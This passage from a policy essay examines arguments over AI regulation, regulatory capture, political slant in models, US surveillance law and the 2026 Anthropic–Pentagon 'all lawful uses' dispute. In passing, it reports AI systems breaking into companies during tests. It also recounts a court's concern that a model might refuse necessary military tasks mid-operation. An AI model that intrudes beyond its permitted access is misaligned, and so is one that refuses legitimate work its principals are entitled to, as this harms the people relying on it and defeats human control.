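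Thiel and Wolfe's own examples led to arrangements far short of world government. They cite *One World or None?*, a 1946 film that demanded worldwide control of atomic energy, and say the Cold War pushed the project aside. Governments eventually created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has about 2,500 staff and inspects nuclear sites but cannot arrest anyone. Thiel and Wolfe then say President Kennedy revived the idea of world government in a speech in June 1963. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It created no new authority, and any member could leave with three months' notice.

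Inspectors under the treaty against chemical weapons can visit commercial chemical plants, though their authority covers only chemicals. By 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared.

Thiel could reply that these bodies stayed small because they were weak. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Syria used chemical weapons after promising to give them up. If one uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, a treaty that fails this often would not be enough, and its supporters would ask for stronger powers. Scher and colleagues already propose restrictions on research because they expect that, as algorithms improve, policing computers alone will stop working. So arms control shows that governments can cooperate on one technology without creating a world state, but not that they can prevent every violation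 that way.

Financial surveillance is better evidence for Thiel. In his lectures he named "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" as features of the system he fears. Governments founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to stop drug dealers from laundering money. Its members extended its work to terrorist financing in 2001 and to the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. Governments built separate systems to exchange bank data for tax purposes. Thiel complains that American citizens can no longer escape their country's taxes by moving abroad. The United States has claimed the right to tax citizens abroad since the 1860s, but for most of that time it had no practical way to find their foreign accounts. Exchanging records made an old law enforceable, and AI would do much the same if Argument A is right.

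This power went mostly to national governments, especially the United States, because so many international payments use dollars. Thiel partly accepts this, since he calls the United States both the most likely source of a world state and the main resistance to one. His warning about fear therefore applies better to national governments than to a world government. For example, Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

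### How much depends on the size of AI

*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers its own secular version of Thiel's case. It argues that would-be tyrants exaggerate threats to justify their power, so people should be suspicious when a movement demands sacrifices to counter a threat that is not very big. The post quotes Thiel's view that AI is roughly as important as the internet was in the late 1990s.

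If he is right, a worldwide system to control AI would be far out of proportion. But AI systems have since broken into companies during tests, and Anthropic says that its model leads a quarter of its own AI research, so his estimate looks low. According to the post, when he was asked about AI becoming the only technology that matters, he said that this would probably leave a small number of players in control, which he found uncomfortable. Anyone who shares his fear of unchecked power but expects more from AI therefore has a reason to want some limits on the companies that build it.

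### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission when he developed a theory of why bad regulations attract good people. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* explains it with the example that gave the theory its name. Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong, and bootleggers wanted it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get the ban passed, but the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it.

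Yandle noted in his original 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, that London weavers had obtained protection through a clause in Magna Carta, and that some airline executives missed the uniform prices regulators had once imposed. Businesses want "protection from competition, from technological change", he wrote in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025). The airlines are a good example. For four decades a federal board decided who could fly between American cities, and it never admitted a new major airline.

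Andreessen applied the theory to AI in a 2023 essay for his investment firm, a16z. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI could kill everyone, and his bootleggers are those who profit from the panic. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which campaigners hoped would restrain the largest American banks, but he says those banks are now much larger.

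The evidence from this example is mixed. Very few new banks opened in the years after the act, which supports him, although low interest rates also made new banks less profitable. But Citigroup's assets grew more slowly than inflation between 2008 and 2022, and the large banks lobbied hard against much of the law. Yandle himself called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). The theory can explain how a rule passed without showing whether the rule is a good one.

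### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of where AI was heading. Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge a week later. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

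Rules can hurt small firms because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a firm's size. A safety rule that costs $2 million a year would take 0.4% of revenue from a company with $500 million in revenue, and 20% from a start-up with $10 million. If the accusation of regulatory capture is right, we would expect Anthropic to have supported rules that apply to both.

The main law Anthropic supported, California's SB 53, instead places its heaviest duties on frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. In his reply to Sacks, Amodei cited this exemption for smaller firms and pointed out that start-ups were among Anthropic's customers. The law creates no licence and does not let officials block a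 model, so it has little in common with the airline board.

Anthropic may still have gained something from the law. It was already publishing a safety plan, so complying was less expensive for it than for rivals that had done less. But those rivals were companies such as Meta, which can easily afford to write a plan.

### What the companies asked for

The behaviour of other large companies fits the theory even less well. If strict rules protect the leading firms, those firms should want them. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models liable for some disasters. Anthropic first asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill.

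In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed something much more like the airline board when he told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. The capture charge was plausible then, because a licensing agency can keep competitors out. Two years later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI had also asked the federal government in March 2025 to shield AI companies from state laws. That summer, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Sacks supported and Amodei opposed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

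New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. It takes effect in January 2027. Before the signing, Leading the Future, the political network backed by Andreessen's firm and other investors, had begun campaigning against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

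In 2026, according to WIRED, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would protect frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, provided the developers had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have given developers a large private benefit in return for a safety duty, as Yandle's theory predicts, but the benefit was protection from lawsuits and had little to do with keeping out start-ups.

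The state's 2025 ban on AI therapy follows the original pattern more closely. Legislators acted after reports of chatbots giving dangerous advice to vulnerable people, and a professional association of social workers supported the ban, which also protects its members from a cheap competitor. The bootleggers here were therapists, not AI companies. That doesn't show the ban was a mistake, since chatbots did give dangerous advice.

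These cases suggest that the industry has gained more from weakening rules than from writing strict ones. This is also regulatory capture, but the kind the left usually complains about. A national law could involve both kinds. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was calling for mandatory federal safety rules, and a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws would suit the largest companies. A licensing system would be open to Andreessen's original charge.

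### Political opinions in AI models

Andreessen's essay compares training AI models to content moderation on social media. He argues that once companies have a system for removing the worst material, governments and activists demand that they remove more. He says the people who decide what AI models may output come from a narrow group of "American coastal elites" and calls them "thought police". He accepts that every platform must restrict some content, such as child pornography. He also uses "AI alignment" to mean the control of offensive or false statements, which is not what safety researchers usually mean by it. A model's refusal to help build a biological weapon, for example, is not a political opinion.

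Many studies have found that language models lean left by American standards. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues, compared nine models' answers to opinion polls with those of the American public. Models that had learned only from text were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. Training on human feedback moved the answers towards those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, and most scored left of centre. Models that had learned only from text scored near the centre, but often because their answers made little sense.

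Such tests can mislead because they force a model to choose from a list. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models often answer differently when they can reply in their own words. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall avoided this problem in 2025 by asking more than 10,000 Americans to judge full answers from 24 models. Republicans and Democrats both saw an overall slant to the left, and Republicans saw a larger one. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

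The slant is therefore real, and the later training probably causes part of it, but none of these studies can show that anyone intended it. The people who rate answers during training may have opinions of their own, but those on an early OpenAI project do not seem to have been a coastal elite. Of the 19 raters who answered a demographic survey, fewer than a fifth were American, and the largest groups came from the Philippines and Bangladesh. However, OpenAI wrote the instructions the raters were given.

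A company can also give a model a political slant unintentionally, even when it tries to train the model only on facts. Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained models to score statements for truthfulness, using data meant to be purely factual. The models still gave higher scores to left-wing political statements, especially on climate and trade unions. The data may have contained hidden political cues, or some left-wing statements may have resembled well-established facts.

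Evidence of intent has to come from what companies say and do. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after it drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Google admitted it had deliberately trained the model to show a range of people, but said it had not meant this to apply to historical scenes. But in the clearest case of a company steering a model's politics, the shift was to the right. Elon Musk complained publicly that his company's model, Grok, gave left-wing answers, and in 2025 The New York Times found that changes to Grok's instructions had moved many of its answers to the right.

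Andreessen is right that control over what models say is a form of power, whoever holds it. Governments have begun to claim it too. China has required AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values" since 2023. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order does not apply to models sold to the public, but officials decide what counts as neutral, and a company that wants government contracts has reason to please them.

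### Who gains from the argument

Andreessen says anyone who gets a salary or grant for spreading alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger. By the same standard, a venture capitalist who argues against regulation is one too, because his firm owns shares in companies that would have to pay for compliance. Sacks was also an investor. Anthropic sells AI and profits from a reputation for being careful with it.

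Lichtenberg makes the same kind of objection to Thiel, saying that Thiel's Antichrist looks like everyone who might constrain his investments. Thiel's complaints about financial surveillance also fit the interests of a rich man. According to SpaceDaily, he said that tax treaties and sanctions leave the wealthy with only an "illusion of power and autonomy".

Palantir complicates the libertarian charge because it earns most when government agencies buy a lot of surveillance and nobody supervises them closely, which is the combination Argument A warns about. A government that wanted to monitor every keystroke would need software like Palantir's, and Reason notes that the columnist Ross Douthat has raised with Thiel the possibility that the Antichrist could use it. Thiel also has a financial interest in the company Sacks accuses. His venture firm, Founders Fund, helped to lead a funding round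 for Anthropic in February 2026, so he would share the profits if Anthropic did capture its regulators.

Everyone in this dispute stands to gain from their own position, so self-interest cannot show who is right. It is more informative to ask whether people ever argue against their own interests. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence of sincerity, because the law placed so little burden on it. Its opposition to the Illinois bill is better evidence, since the bill would have protected Anthropic from lawsuits too.

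### The same suspicion from left and right

The class critics and the libertarians both think powerful people use talk of catastrophe as a pretext, and they often accuse the same companies, but they disagree about who is in charge. The class critics blame owners, including Thiel and Andreessen. In *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026) call Thiel a "data overlord" and the hidden power behind the Trump presidency. Thiel and Andreessen themselves blame regulators, academics, foundations and the large firms that cooperate with them.

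Libertarians and left-wing critics would respond differently to the same abuse. Suppose a large AI company persuaded a licensing agency to reject its competitors. A libertarian would abolish the licence, so that there was no licensing power to capture. A left-wing critic would keep the agency but add workers and members of the public to its board, or take the company into public ownership. The libertarian remedy does nothing about employers who use AI to watch their staff, while the left-wing remedy gives more power to a state that the next president might control.

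Libertarians and the left have more in common when the government is the customer. Limits on what the police may buy from Palantir would reduce the power of the state, which libertarians want, and the profits of a surveillance company, which the left wants. Both sides could support such limits without deciding whether the danger from superintelligence is real.

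## What the law allows governments to do with AI

Any limit on what the police may buy would have to cover data as well as software. American agencies can buy records that they would need a judge's permission to demand, and language models have made those records much more useful.

### Warrants and the third-party doctrine

Since 1967 the Supreme Court has held that officials conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment when they intrude on something a person reasonably expects to keep private. Police need a warrant for most searches. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and specify what they want to search.

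The third-party doctrine removes much of this protection from records that companies hold. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court ruled that a suspect could not expect privacy in information he had shared with his bank, so agents could obtain his records without a warrant. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Justice Sotomayor questioned this rule in *Jones* because people now reveal so much to companies in daily life.

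*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. The FBI suspected Timothy Carpenter of taking part in several shop robberies and obtained 127 days of location records from his phone companies, with 12,898 locations, or about 101 a day. The agents had a court order, but the law behind it required only reasonable grounds to think the records were relevant, which is easier to show than the probable cause needed for a warrant. The Court held, by five votes to four, that police generally need a warrant for seven days or more of such records. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that people can hardly avoid carrying a phone, so they do not really choose to share every movement with the phone company. He also stressed how cheaply police could reconstruct someone's past movements, a point close to premise 1 of Argument A.

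Roberts called the decision narrow. It left the rules for bank records and dialled numbers in place and did not consider collection for national security.

### Why agencies say they can buy the data

Commercially available information is personal data, such as location or browsing records, that anyone, including a government agency, can buy. A weather app, for example, may ask for a phone's location and pass it to an advertising company, which sells it to a data broker. A government agency can then buy it from the broker.

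In a January 2021 memo to Congress, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy phone location data from brokers. The usual argument is that the government forced Carpenter's phone companies to hand over his records, whereas a broker sells willingly and to almost anyone. Phone users also agreed to share their location with the app that collected it. A 1986 privacy law stops phone companies from volunteering customer records to the government in most cases, but it does not cover most brokers. On this reading, an agency that would need a warrant to demand a week of someone's location records from a phone company can buy a year of them from a broker without one.

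Critics reply that Roberts's reasoning depended on how much the records reveal, which doesn't change when the government pays for them. Tapping "allow" on a weather app is also poor evidence that someone has agreed to police tracking. The agencies have the stronger argument about what the Court decided, though the critics have the stronger one about its reasoning. Judges have had few chances to settle the question, because people seldom find out that an agency has bought their data.

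The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search Americans' location data. The agency's own rules required that permission, and the agency could change them. In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence concluded that purchased data covers nearly everyone and includes facts that agencies could once obtain only by targeting a person. In March 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators that the bureau buys commercially available information.

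### From lawful fragments to a profile

A few purchased facts can identify someone even if the broker has removed every name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phone spends its nights in a neighbourhood of 1,500 people. It spends working days at a hospital that employs one in 200 of them, Friday afternoons at a mosque that one in ten attends, and some mornings at a school that one in 20 visits. If these habits are unrelated, the number of residents who would match by chance is

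1,500 × 1/200 × 1/10 × 1/20 ≈ 0.04

The owner is therefore almost certainly the only match. Real movements are about as distinctive. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone records.

A language model can then use public records and social-media posts to identify the phone's owner and write a profile of them. The agencies interpret the law as requiring no warrant for any of this. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Faiza Patel (2026) warns that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans.

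Some judges consider the whole profile, not just each fact in it. In 2020 Baltimore's police hired a company to fly planes that photographed most of the city by day, with each person visible only as a dot. A federal appeals court ruled eight to seven in 2021 that police needed a warrant to use the images, because they could follow the dots for days and combine them with other records to identify people.

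It is hard to say in advance how many lawfully gathered facts add up to an unlawful search. The majority in *Carpenter* chose seven days of phone location records to decide the case before it and did not say whether six would have been different. An officer has to know the answer before searching, so a legislature could draw this line better than a court.

### Section 702

American agencies also obtain Americans' messages through a programme aimed at foreigners. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them compel American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When an American writes to one of those targets, the agencies collect the American's message too. The FBI can then search this material for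 an American's name or email address without a warrant.

Defenders of the programme say such a search is not a new intrusion. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Congress in January that requiring a second approval for information the government already holds would be a mistake, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Privacy advocates answer that the government never had to justify collecting the American's messages, because it was targeting someone else. The advocates have the better argument when an agent searches for an American by name, because the search then concerns a person no judge has considered.

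The FBI's own figures suggest that internal rules can reduce searches for Americans' data. It ran 119,383 of these searches in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024, the year Congress wrote the bureau's approval procedures into law. The number rose by about a third in 2025, to 7,413. The count may become less informative as agencies adopt AI, because the law defines a query as the use of search terms to retrieve messages. A model could summarise everything a foreign target had received and list the Americans involved without anyone typing in an American's name. A warrant rule for queries might not apply to that kind of analysis unless Congress wrote it to do so.

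Congress failed to agree on a long renewal in the spring of 2026, and the authority lapsed on 12 June. Collection continued under a one-year approval that a special court had granted in March. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that the approval runs until 17 March 2027. In November three senior officials asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters in both parties hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

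More than 25 civil-society groups oppose that plan. They want a full debate, a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages, and an end to government purchases from data brokers. The requirement would not protect foreigners, so an agency could still search for a Nigerian journalist's emails without a warrant.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. Montana restricted such purchases in 2025, but a state law does not bind federal agencies. In November 2026 the civil-society groups were still asking Congress to restrict them.

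### "All lawful uses"

A contract that permits "all lawful uses" of an AI model therefore allows a good deal of surveillance. In early 2026 the phrase set off a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough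 for such weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

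Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He supported using AI for foreign intelligence. But he pointed out that the government could already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He thought current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though he did not rule out such weapons permanently. He wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and that it would help the Pentagon move to another supplier if necessary.

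The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The government normally reserves that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

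### What the other companies accepted

Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses of its models on classified systems, according to press reports in February. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order. The agreement also permitted all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said the contract cited existing legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and left the company in charge of its own technical safeguards. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater".

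After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against intentionally surveilling Americans, including with purchased personal data. Google signed a classified agreement in April that covered any lawful government purpose, according to press reports. The agreement reportedly stated that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

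OpenAI's clause on purchased data is stricter than federal law, which still lets agencies buy the data. But the word "intentional" weakens the clause. Under Section 702, for example, the government collects Americans' messages without targeting the people who wrote them, and it could argue that using a model to read those messages is not intentional surveillance of those people. The Americans affected also cannot enforce OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and they may never learn of a breach.

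### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On 26 March Judge Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a measure while a case continues. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the administration then removed the designation under the law at issue in her court and cleared the way for other agencies to keep using Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the other law. The judges gave more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war with Iran than to one company's financial losses.

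In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. Section 3252, the law before her, concerns an adversary who might sabotage a military system. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or alter the model once it was in place, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his officials emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

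The D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the law in that case, section 4713, is broad and covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. The company's good intentions made no difference to the ruling. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting its terms, not for criticising it.

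Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. This seems the more natural reading of a law about securing supply chains. A supplier that states its limits in the contract lets the buyer go elsewhere, unlike one that deceives the buyer by secretly weakening the product. But the majority's worry was practical, because military software that declines a task mid-operation can get people killed even if the supplier gave warning.

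On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority's reading would cover almost every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Groups that rarely agree had supported the company earlier in the case, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers and a group of Catholic theologians (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

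On 20 November, while the request was still pending, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

### Who should decide what is acceptable?

The best reason to let elected governments decide how to use lawful tools is that voters can remove a president and judges can overrule him, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company for a bad judgement about surveillance. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael said in a court declaration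 that Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, the Pentagon was right to reject that arrangement. The government's lawyer also feared that Anthropic would add new limits later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

A company is normally free to decide what it sells, and a contract that limits an agency to "lawful" uses of AI is a weak safeguard where Congress has not updated the law to cover the technology. The agency's own lawyers usually interpret the law first, often in secret. A supplier that agrees to every lawful use also agrees in advance to any use that a later Congress or court permits.

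These principles conflict less than they appeared to in the dispute. The Pentagon could reject a restricted product, and Anthropic could lose the contract. The trouble came when Hegseth also tried to cut the company off from every firm that works with the military. A company's refusal would also become a veto if no other supplier had a comparable model, but in this case OpenAI replaced Anthropic almost at once.

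A company's veto would itself be a form of elite control. Hegseth complained about "unelected tech executives", and a socialist could make the same complaint. The company could also drop its two limits if they cost it too much money. It went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so it now has many more investors to satisfy.

Anthropic also accepted military uses of its AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, but not of anyone else. The Pentagon used Claude to support its operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according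 to Freedom Bunker.

A class critic can therefore say, correctly, that Anthropic was defending its own version of military AI rather than opposing it. That doesn't make its refusal insincere, because the company risked a large business to keep the limits. The limits would protect Americans much better as a statute, which would also bind xAI, OpenAI and Google.

### Europe's exemptions

The European Union has put some limits of this kind into law. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned several uses of AI outright. They include:

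- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring people's political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from their faces or other biometric data.

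Article 5 also allows police to use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours and delete the results if it is refused.

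Article 2(3) removes much of this protection where it might matter most, by exempting AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by government agencies or private contractors. If a city's police and the national intelligence service use identical software to recognise faces at a demonstration, the police must obey Article 5 but the intelligence service need not, provided its sole purpose is national security. Governments have some freedom to decide what counts as a threat to national security, and France's use of emergency powers against climate activists in 2015 shows how broadly they can apply such a category.

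The EU exempts intelligence services from its AI-specific bans because its treaties leave national security to member states. Those services still have to obey other laws. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it.

The Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU that includes most European countries, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. Article 3 similarly lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect human-rights law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

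European law is therefore considerably stricter than American law on police use of AI, but the two are much closer on use by intelligence agencies. A European version of the Pentagon's contract could permit "all lawful uses" without the AI Act applying to most of them.

### American rules and watchdogs

In the United States, presidents have written most of the rules on how federal agencies use AI and can rewrite them without asking Congress. In March 2024 President Biden's budget office told civilian agencies to assess any AI that affected people's rights and to stop using systems that failed its minimum standards. The Trump administration replaced these rules in April 2025. Its version still required agencies to test "high-impact" systems, keep them under human oversight and provide a way to appeal, but senior agency officials could waive these requirements. Neither version covered national-security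 systems.

A separate framework from October 2024 did cover them and, among other things, barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies in January 2025. A year later, Hegseth told the Pentagon to include the phrase "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services.

The bodies that check on agencies have also lost strength. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the September 2001 attacks to review counterterrorism programmes. It has access to secret material that journalists and most courts never see. In 2023, for example, the board disclosed that a court had authorised a "highly sensitive technique" for Section 702 collection the year before, according to Grayer's *FISA* (2026). The board also warned that year that the programme posed significant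 risks to privacy and civil liberties (Reason, *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'*, 2026).

In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one member on the five-seat board, which needs three to act officially. Two of the dismissed members sued. A federal judge ruled in their favour in May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, including the one at the Pentagon. Another judge found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but did not reinstate them.

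These events support premise 3 of Argument A more directly than the slowness of Congress does, because a president weakened existing checks within weeks. But not every check has failed. Lin ruled against the president over Anthropic, and because Section 702 lapsed, the administration has had to ask Congress to restore it.

### What lawyers propose

The most widely supported reform would require agencies to get a warrant to buy data if they would need one to demand the same data from a company. They could still buy a phone directory or a satellite map without a warrant. Officials object that foreign spies and advertisers could keep buying data that the FBI could not. That objection has some force, but it also supports restricting sales to everyone. Congress took a small step in that direction in 2024, when it barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries.

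Requiring a warrant to buy data would not restrict the use of records the government already holds, such as tax returns, benefit claims and visa files. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to share more of their unclassified data with one another, which makes those records easier to combine. Some lawyers therefore want limits on bulk analysis as well as on collection. Under such limits, an agency could search its files for a named suspect, but to run a model over the records of millions of people not under suspicion, it would need a court order or a law permitting that particular use, such as detecting tax fraud.

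Courts and auditors can enforce such limits only if they know what officials did. In April 2026 the House passed a bill on Section 702 that would have required a written justification to the director of national intelligence for every search of Americans' data and punished deliberate misuse with up to five years in prison, according to KIOS. The Senate did not take it up, because House Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. Written reasons do little good if they are as vague as the ones American police enter for number-plate searches. A useful log for an AI system would record the data it used, the instructions an officer gave it and any action that followed. Someone outside the agency should hold a copy, because officials could have the log switched off, just as officials in Mali had a warrant check removed.

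An outside reviewer needs protection from the people under review. Congress could restore the privacy board, but a president who can dismiss its members can disable it again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is harder to disable because the president cannot dismiss its head. To inspect intelligence systems, the office would need security clearances and more technical staff. *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* (Goitein, 2026) argues that the government has used Section 702 to evade privacy protections for too long. An auditor with full access could test claims like this.

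People who are harmed also need to be able to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged Section 702, and the Supreme Court dismissed their case because they could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their messages. The programme's secrecy had made that proof almost impossible. Requiring the government to notify people once an investigation is over would remove this obstacle in many cases. Federal law already lets victims of some deliberate surveillance violations claim at least $10,000 from the government, and Congress could extend that right to unlawful purchases and AI profiles. Someone a model has wrongly identified as a suspect would also need the right to see the profile and have it corrected, including every copy the agency has passed on.

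## Checks built into AI systems and AI projects

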